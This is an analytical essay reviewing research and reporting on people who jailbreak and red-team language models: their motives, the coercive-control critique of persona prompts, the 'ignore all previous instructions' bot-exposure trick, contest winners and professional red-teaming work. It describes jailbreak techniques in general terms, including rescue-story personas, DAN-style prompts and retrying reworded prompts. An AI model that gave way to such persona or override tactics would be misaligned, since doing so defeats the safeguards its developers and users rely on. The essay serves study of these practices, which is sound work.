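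Keturakis, of Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, worries that people will become predictable as they leave more decisions to algorithms. He thinks deliberate misuse lets them be authors again. He reports that in March 2024 a jailbreak got ChatGPT to describe a virus that would make mice turn people into pencils. "Stupid?" he asks, and answers that the user has regained the right to behave unpredictably.

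Keturakis's evidence is a close reading of prompts he chose as typical from two public collections. Many tell a story in which the company has wronged the model and the user comes to its rescue. He compares the prompts' fast, emotional style to that of conspiracy theories, which also skip details and jump to consequences.

Some jailbreakers, including the interviewees who were making art, think of what they do as creative, but people can enjoy being creative without resisting anything. In the published quotations, no jailbreaker mentions regaining authorship from algorithms, and Keturakis himself says that the largest group of users jailbreak for fun.

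Many jailbreakers also aren't authors in the ordinary sense, because they paste in prompts that strangers wrote. Even the prompts people write themselves may be derivative. Keturakis finds that prompts work better with popular characters and familiar plots, because the model has learned from so much text about them. This is a little awkward for his argument that jailbreaking is a way to escape predictability, because the most effective prompts rely on clichés, though the model's answers may still be surprising.

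Keturakis also sometimes reads too much into a prompt. One jailbreak uses a name from the video game series *The Elder Scrolls*, and he says the writer clearly chose the name because the internet contains so much material about the games. He may be right, but the writer may just have liked the games, and Keturakis could have tried to ask.

His most useful comparison is with hypnosis. Some doctors in the late nineteenth century hoped hypnotized patients would reveal hidden truths, but found they often described things that had never happened because they didn't want to disappoint the hypnotist. A jailbroken chatbot may likewise write whatever the user seems to want, so there is good reason to be careful about treating its answers as secrets. Keturakis also suggests adapting the ethics of hypnosis, which required that the patient consent and benefit. He doesn't think rules made for people can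 apply directly to a chatbot, so he replaces the patient's interests with those of society. That standard permits the pencil virus but not working instructions for a weapon.

### Asking a bot for a cupcake recipe

Governments and companies can use language models to run social media accounts that post propaganda, and many similar posts can make an opinion look more widespread than it is. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that ordinary users can help by exposing these bots, and call this an emerging form of civic peacebuilding.

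In Day and colleagues' scenario, somebody who suspects that an account posting about a war is a bot replies telling it to ignore its previous orders and do something harmless, such as provide a cupcake recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone reading the thread can see that it is probably automated. If a confused human answers, they say, no harm is done. They like this approach because it changes how people interpret the propaganda without suppressing anybody's speech.

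The scenario is arguably closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, since chatbot makers don't forbid talk of cupcakes. More importantly, the only evidence for it is an unverified screenshot that circulated on Reddit. Day and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied what these users experience, how well the method works or whether exposing a bot calms a conflict. They also say that platforms and governments would have to act for the method to make a large-scale difference.

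They recognize that a better model may ignore the instruction to post a recipe, which could persuade onlookers that the account is human. People can also post a recipe as a joke and be mistaken for bots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users test 1,000 suspicious accounts, of which 100 are bots. If half the bots and 2% of the humans post a recipe, that makes 50 bots and 18 people, so 74% of the accounts that post one are bots. If newer bots comply only 5% of the time, five bots and the same 18 people post recipes, so only 22% are bots. The test then catches fewer bots, and a recipe is weaker evidence that an account is one.

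A wrong accusation may also do harm. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of bot accusations on Twitter, found that people mostly used "bot" to deny that the person they were talking to was human. It also warned against treating the accusations as evidence that an account was automated. Asking for a recipe is friendlier than calling someone a bot, and it at least tests whether they are one. But in an argument about a war, the other person could easily take it as an insult, and the argument would escalate.

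Day and colleagues interviewed nobody who had tried this, so "peacebuilding" is their own word for it. The Reddit post they cite for the screenshot was on r/madlads, and its title was a joke about the "absolute mad-lad" actually providing the recipe. Whoever posted it may have cared deeply about propaganda, but they presented the screenshot as something funny.

### Who gets freed?

Jailbreakers often borrow the language of liberation from phone jailbreaking. Some prompts tell the model that the user has freed it from its maker. Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance* that this language is misleading. Someone who jailbreaks a phone gets access to what was already underneath the manufacturer's restrictions. A persona-based jailbreak, which gives the model a character to play, adds another identity that the user has designed to obey, rather than uncovering an unrestricted model.

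Keturakis noticed the same thing in the rescue stories. The freed character has to do whatever the user says, so the model falls "from one slavery to another".

Ackles and Whitson then make the stronger claim that one popular jailbreak re-enacts coercive control. Evan Stark, whose book on the subject influenced the law in England and Wales, used this term for a pattern of domination in intimate relationships, in which the abuser may watch, isolate and threaten a partner. The pattern is worse than any single act suggests.

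The argument has four premises:

1. People treat computers socially. Experiments in the 1990s found that users were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew that the machines had no feelings. Researchers can therefore study the relationship between a user and a model as well as the model's output.
2. A language model has no single true self. It can play many characters, and the conversation affects which one it plays.
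3. Training on human ratings makes a model seek approval, so it is vulnerable to pressure that presents a refusal as a failure to please the user.
4. Some persona-based jailbreaks apply this pressure in ways that match coercive control.

The last premise needs the most support. To support it, Ackles and Whitson took categories of control from Stark's book, left out those that require a body, such as physical violence, and compared the prompt line by line with the remaining 12.

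They read only one jailbreak and say that not all of their conclusions apply to others. They make no claim about the intentions or morals of anyone who jailbreaks, and they used Stark's categories to guide their reading, not to measure anything. They also leave open whether AI systems are conscious. In their view, the interaction has the structure of coercive control whatever the model experiences, if anything.

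Both have been victims of coercive control and say this helps them recognize it, which seems likely. It would still be useful to know whether other readers found the same pattern without being told what to look for.

There is a little evidence of controlling behavior elsewhere. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built *RICoTA*, a set of 609 test prompts, from conversations with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Korean forum. They report that users tended to start sexual exchanges or try to "tame" the chatbot. But they picked conversations that contained jailbreak attempts, so the set can't show how common this is, and taming could mean something much milder than coercive control. The interviewee who talked about subjugating AI agents is another possible example.

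### How a jailbreaker might reply

The easiest reply to the complaint about misleading language is that users are freeing themselves. People who jailbroke their iPhones wanted to escape Apple's restrictions, not to free the phone. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's rules can likewise jailbreak ChatGPT to escape them and agree that the character they created has no freedom. This reply does not work for jailbreakers who mean that they are freeing the model.

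It's hard to know how many jailbreakers mean their prompts as protest, because the talk of freedom that these scholars quote comes from the prompts themselves, where the writer is trying to get something from the model. Keturakis thinks rebellion is an effective theme because people respond strongly to it and models imitate human communication. One version of the DAN prompt calls OpenAI an annoying mosquito, which could be sincere contempt or just a line that seemed to help the jailbreak work.

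A second reply is that the company imposed an identity first. If a model has no true self, the polite assistant is also a character that somebody gave it, and the Warwick student describes the training that produced it as discipline. Ackles and Whitson could answer that coercive control is a combination of tactics, so a company that gives a model a cheerful personality hasn't done the same thing as a user who adds threats and isolation. That seems right, but it makes the objection much narrower, because a jailbreak that only asks for a foul-mouthed pirate also imposes an identity without coercing anybody.

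It is also unclear who gets hurt. Coercive control is terrible because a person loses their freedom. A novelist can write a convincing abuser without wronging anyone, although Ackles and Whitson could point out that the novelist isn't using the abuse to make somebody comply. A jailbreak of this kind would do harm only if the model could suffer, the user treated people worse afterwards, or the output hurt someone. Ackles and Whitson set the first possibility aside and present no evidence on the second. The third is a problem with any jailbreak that produces dangerous material, whether or not the prompt is coercive.

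If "rehearsing" coercion means practicing to coerce people, the objection remains a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, since jailbreakers might get used to treating refusal as an obstacle. But they might equally keep fiction and life apart, as most players of violent video games do.

The match with Stark's categories is also open to doubt, because some of them are broad. "Regulation", for example, includes using written rules and setting the terms of every encounter, and the furniture shop's system prompt does both when it limits what the bot may discuss. Researchers could test the match by mixing a random sample of jailbreaks with ordinary system prompts and harmless role-play, then having several people apply the categories without knowing which texts were which. If the jailbreaks matched many more categories than the other texts did, the comparison with coercive control would be much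 more convincing.

Even someone who rejects the comparison might accept its practical lesson. Ackles and Whitson argue that developers can't solve the problem by making models more attentive to users, because the jailbreak exploits that attentiveness. They suggest that a model could check its values against copies of itself that are talking to other users, much as friends and community help protect people from coercive control. They haven't tested this and admit it would raise privacy concerns. Developers already have a simpler outside check, a separate filter, which can make mistakes but isn't designed to please the user.

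The paper leaves out the jailbreakers' side. In their published project notes, Ackles and Whitson mention a collection of replies from the Reddit forum, but they don't analyze it here. Those replies could show whether people who use such prompts talk about freeing the model, controlling it or simply getting the answer they wanted.

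## From hobby to reputation and paid work

One of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted a job attacking language models. Few such jobs existed at the time. Since then, several jailbreakers have won prizes, gathered large followings or gone to work for AI companies. Most of what we know about them comes from journalists, who look for exceptional people, and from organizations with a reason to promote them. Interviews with professional red teamers give a better idea of what the job is like for everyone else.

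### Winning a way in

Valen Tagliabue had a background in psychology when he started attacking models in 2023. He came first in a public competition run by HackAPrompt, which says he won over $5,000, and he co-wrote a paper about it, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). He then won more than $23,000 in Anthropic's contest to test a new safeguard, where he was the first to beat all eight challenges. He later worked with Anthropic, according to Jamie Bartlett's profile of him in the Guardian in April 2026.

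HackAPrompt now describes Tagliabue as a full-time red teamer. It tells his story to promote AI red teaming as a career, so it has little reason to mention entrants who never found a job. Even his winnings, about $28,000 over roughly two years, would have been a small income. They probably helped him more as proof that he could do the work, especially since he hadn't come from computer security.

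Joey Melo got his job more directly. According to IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025), he won a prompt injection challenge held by the security company Pangea, which then hired him to attack AI models. But Melo was already a professional penetration tester, so he moved from one kind of security work to another.

Very few entrants in jailbreaking contests win prize money. Anthropic ran an eight-day contest in February 2025 to test filters meant to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot, and four teams shared $55,000.

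That averages about 885 exchanges and $162 per person. If each exchange took a minute, the average participant worked for nearly 15 hours at $11 an hour, though almost everyone earned nothing. Anthropic paid about 18 cents in prize money per exchange. Many entrants presumably enjoyed themselves or wanted to practice, and wouldn't have thought of it as badly paid work. But the odds are poor for anyone who enters in the hope of a career.

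### Pliny the Liberator

The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter, became the best-known jailbreaker by publishing jailbreaks. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), he wrote about his motives: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He said that a refusal made him "obsessively persistent" and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side.

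He also gave more public-spirited reasons. He wanted people to realize how capable AI already was and how little the filters achieved, and he thought removing a model's "chains" might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. His dislike of being told no is perhaps the most believable reason because it is the least flattering, but it's hard to tell how much each one mattered to him.

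Pliny said he had been jailbreaking models for about nine months and had never jailbroken anything before. He was already doing contract work, including some red teaming. AI companies had warned him but never banned him, and he thought most of them saw public jailbreaking as a service. "In a way we're helping do their job for them," he said. This is a fair description of what companies gain from him, but published jailbreaks also help people who want to misuse them.

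His reputation has grown since. *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a blog profile, reports that he has more than 100,000 followers on X and that TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025. It also says that he got nuclear weapons plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o, citing the VentureBeat article and his original post. But VentureBeat's examples of the jailbreak's output were explicit lyrics and attempts to diagnose X-rays. Stories about famous hackers tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them, which is a good reason to prefer interviews with him.

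Pliny and a colleague have turned down work for large companies, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast he recorded in December 2025. He also chose not to compete for a $30,000 bounty connected with Anthropic's safeguard. He complained of faults in the contest's software and judging, accused the organizers of changing the criteria for success partway through, and wanted the contest data made public. The notes don't include Anthropic's side.

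Pliny's demand for public data fits the way he made his name, since a jailbreaker who publishes everything can show an audience what he has done. Signing a confidentiality agreement may mean letting the company take the credit. The demand also fits the hobbyists' habit of building on one another's finds. Pliny can probably insist on openness because he is famous, but a newcomer who wants a first contract may have to accept the client's terms.

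### Running the place where others meet

A jailbreaker can also gain standing by running a community. Bartlett's second subject, David McCarthy, runs a Discord server with almost 9,000 members and objects to safety filters. Pliny's server began with a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other challenges, and Latent Space gives it 40,000 members by late 2025. (VentureBeat dates its launch to May 2023, which is about three months before Pliny says he started jailbreaking.)

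A Discord server's membership is a poor measure of how many people are active in it. In HackerOne's 11-challenge contest, fewer than half of those who signed up played, and joining a server takes even less effort. Still, whoever runs a large server can decide what members may post and how they treat beginners. Alex Albert had some of this influence when he ran Jailbreak Chat.

Pliny also helps lead BT6, a smaller group that checked the skill and integrity of its 28 members before admitting them. Employers make similar checks, so in this respect the hobbyists have begun to organize as a profession.

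### Do they work harder than the hobbyists of 2022?

Pliny posted his jailbreak of GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI released the model. That is within the range the early interviewees gave for a single attack, 15 minutes to an afternoon, and he also had months of practice and a stock of earlier prompts to adapt. He stands out more for how often he does it, since Latent Space credits him with jailbreaking every frontier model, meaning the most advanced ones.

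The Anthropic contest gives a similar result. The average of 885 exchanges comes to about 110 for each of the eight challenges, or a little under two hours per challenge at one exchange a minute. A few determined people probably had thousands of exchanges while many gave up early. Anyone who wanted the largest prizes also needed a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many different forbidden questions, which is much harder than getting one funny answer.

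So people who make careers of jailbreaking keep at it for years, through many changes of model, when most people would have lost interest, though they may not spend longer on each attack than a keen amateur did in 2022.

Pliny and his colleague consider jailbreaking "99% intuition and bonding with the model", according to Latent Space. But retrying a prompt, which takes more patience than intuition, can also work. Pliny told VentureBeat that when someone claimed one of his prompts had stopped working, a few retries or changes of wording were enough to get it working again.

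### What an employer wants

Professional red teamers often have much less freedom than Pliny. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for tech companies, outsourcing firms or government projects. The interviewees were between 19 and 35, and all but two were men. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

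Working for an organization can make jailbreaking more systematic and give jailbreakers someone to report to. One participant, who worked for a tech company, described days spent reading about new threats, planning tests with colleagues, setting up a testing environment, and writing a report for the departments that could fix the problems. He found the work very meaningful. Many of the early hobbyists, by contrast, had no organized notes, and a hobbyist who reports a jailbreak to a company may never get a reply.

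But the organization also decides what to look for. One participant checked a chatbot that wrote comments under people's social media posts. His manager gave the team a list of forbidden keywords, and each of the four members watched for a different part of the list. They discussed their keywords but had no broader goal. Another participant, who worked on a government chatbot as an outside expert, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would repeat any of them.

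A list like this wouldn't help anyone find a failure that nobody had imagined. The Reddit user who got ChatGPT to display a hidden block of text, for example, wasn't checking for keywords. But someone with a list has to test the boring items as well as the funny ones, so they may find failures that people on a playful forum would ignore.

Some managers did want a limited kind of originality. One told the expert with the sensitive terms to use his imagination and avoid published strategies, because the engineers would already have blocked those. That assumption is risky, since Shen and colleagues found that small changes of wording could make an old jailbreak work again. Another participant thought that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative, because they looked for weaknesses where the developers expected them.

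### When the boss wants the defenders to win

Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release. By then a serious flaw is expensive to fix, and developers are unlikely to welcome the person who finds it.

In one project, an outsourced red team attacked a weather forecasting system and got it to produce false reports of disasters. The managers found these entertaining enough to consider using them in social media promotion. But the team also paused the system's weather sensors, and the defenders, known as the blue team, couldn't fix the flaw. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," a participant told Ren and colleagues. Another outsourced tester said his boss had hinted at the same thing on the fifth day of testing.

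A hobbyist doesn't have this problem. Nobody can order Pliny to go easy on OpenAI's models, and failing to jailbreak one would hurt his pride at most. An employer's fear of bad news is therefore a good reason to let outsiders test a product too. One participant's company already does something like this by recruiting especially aggressive users to join its professional red teamers.

Regulation doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a company may stop looking for harms once it satisfies the regulator. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. At such a company, a red teamer who tests for harms beyond the official list creates work that nobody asked for.

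These complaints are serious, but they come from 17 people recruited through social networks and then through one another. The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on speech, and American red teamers may have quite different targets. The interviewees were also younger and mostly newer to the work than the professionals in the 2022–23 study, so the contrast between hobbyists and employees isn't purely about pay.

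### Turning jailbreaks into measurements

Many professionals also have to produce quantitative results. The 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed work with datasets of attacks, which let a company run the same prompts on every model and compare the results. Some practitioners started from public jailbreaks they had seen "in the wild", so a prompt that a hobbyist wrote as a joke can become part of a company's tests.

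The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that get a harmful reply. If a company runs the same 500 prompts on each of two models, and one gives 25 harmful replies while the other gives 50, the rates are 5% and 10%, so the first model did better on these prompts. This is much fairer than comparing two screenshots, but a hobbyist working alone would seldom have the patience to do it.

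However, the comparison covers only what the dataset contains. A test of single messages would miss the limerick that the furniture shop's bot eventually wrote. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stress that evaluations tend to miss risks that can arise over many turns of a conversation, or between languages and cultures.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, defines harm by the preferences of human raters, while another, AdvBench, defines it as breaking the model's safety constraints. The same model could do well by one definition and badly by the other. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that people partly create the harms they measure through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics.

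That claim is right about what gets attention, since developers are more likely to fix a failure that lowers a score than one that has no category. But it is a little strong if it suggests that the harms aren't real, because instructions for a bomb are dangerous regardless of their label in the dataset.

The practitioners disagreed about how open-ended red teaming should be. Some saw it as exploration and others as classification, depending largely on their academic background. The explorers sound more like the hobbyists, who often changed their goal when they found something more interesting. Someone whose job is to fill a category with test prompts can't do this as easily, even if the new goal turns out to matter more.

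### Acting the part of a wrongdoer

A red teamer may have to write as a violent racist to find out whether a model would help one. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this work, which they call "interactional labor", can damage the tester's mental health. The tester repeatedly plays someone who wants to do harm, works out what harm might follow and records the result.

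Content moderators also see terrible things, but a red teamer has coaxed the model into producing them and may feel partly responsible. Pendse and colleagues explain the danger using *moral injury*, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. They also draw on a theory that people become distressed when the person they seem to be doesn't match the person they think they ought to be. For example, someone who has successfully imitated an abuser all day might start to wonder why they found it so easy.

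Pendse and colleagues base their proposals for protecting red teamers on comparisons with four other professions.

| What the red teamer does | Profession with a similar task |
|---|---|
| Plays a malicious person | Actor |
| Comes to terms with their own part in possible harm | Mental health professional |
| Documents disturbing material | Conflict photographer |
| Reviews such material over and over | Content moderator |

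Each comparison is imperfect. An actor playing a murderer usually has a script and knows how the scene will end, while a red teamer improvises and can't be sure what the model will write. A conflict photographer, unlike a red teamer, sees real people suffer. The comparisons are a sensible source of ideas for helping red teamers, but they can't show how many need help.

Some of the other evidence Pendse and colleagues cite is also indirect, such as studies of soldiers who killed and of slaughterhouse workers, whose victims were real. A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a simulated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that a chatbot could upset someone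 who knows it is a program, but stress during a half-hour experiment is not the same as lasting injury.

Pendse and colleagues cite earlier research in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Red teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positively about their tasks. Both findings can be true, because people get different assignments and react differently to them.

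Tagliabue told Bartlett he had felt euphoria as well as distress, which suggests that one person can react both ways. The thrill of getting past a safeguard could easily keep someone doing work that also upsets them, though we can't tell from one man's account how common this is.

Nobody seems to have tested the central claim that playing the wrongdoer is worse than reading what the model writes. Researchers could test it by asking one group to get mildly unpleasant replies from a model and another to read the same replies, then comparing how the two groups felt a few days later. If there were no difference, employers could concentrate on limiting exposure to disturbing material and worry less about the role-play.

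### Who looks after a hobbyist?

Pendse and colleagues want some protections that red teamers can adopt themselves and others that their organizations should put in place. They regard the organizational protections as a matter of workplace safety, which employers have a duty to provide. They also point to OpenAI's guidance on working with outside red teamers, which mentions mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent.

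A hobbyist has no employer to provide any of these. They can see a therapist if they can afford one, and their compensation is usually amusement or some likes. They take part freely, but their consent may not be well informed. A person who starts by asking a chatbot for rude limericks probably hasn't thought about how they will feel after a month of asking for worse things.

Employees don't necessarily fare better. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One participant said that staff had to look after their own mental health, and another compared labelling harmful material to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. A woman at an online retailer said that managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women after men complained that it affected their lives. Ren and colleagues see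 this as part of a wider pattern in which people with little power do the worst work. They may be right, but the evidence for this reassignment comes mainly from her.

Hobbyists are in some ways better off than professionals. They can choose a harmless target, stop when they feel sick and tell their friends about it. Professionals may have a quota of horrible prompts and a confidentiality agreement that bars them from discussing the work. Pendse and colleagues note that content moderators rarely get public recognition or see what good they have done, whereas a hobbyist who posts a clever jailbreak may get hundreds of admiring replies.

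Admirers can make it harder to stop, however. Someone with 100,000 followers who expect a jailbreak on the day of every big release has an informal deadline. Amateurs who hope to be hired are arguably in the worst position, because they may take on the most disturbing targets to impress an employer who has no obligations to them yet.

A Discord server is the closest thing many hobbyists have to a workplace. The people who run these servers could warn newcomers about upsetting material, keep it in a separate channel and check on members who seem to be struggling. This would take little effort, and members would probably take the advice more seriously from a fellow jailbreaker than from an AI company.
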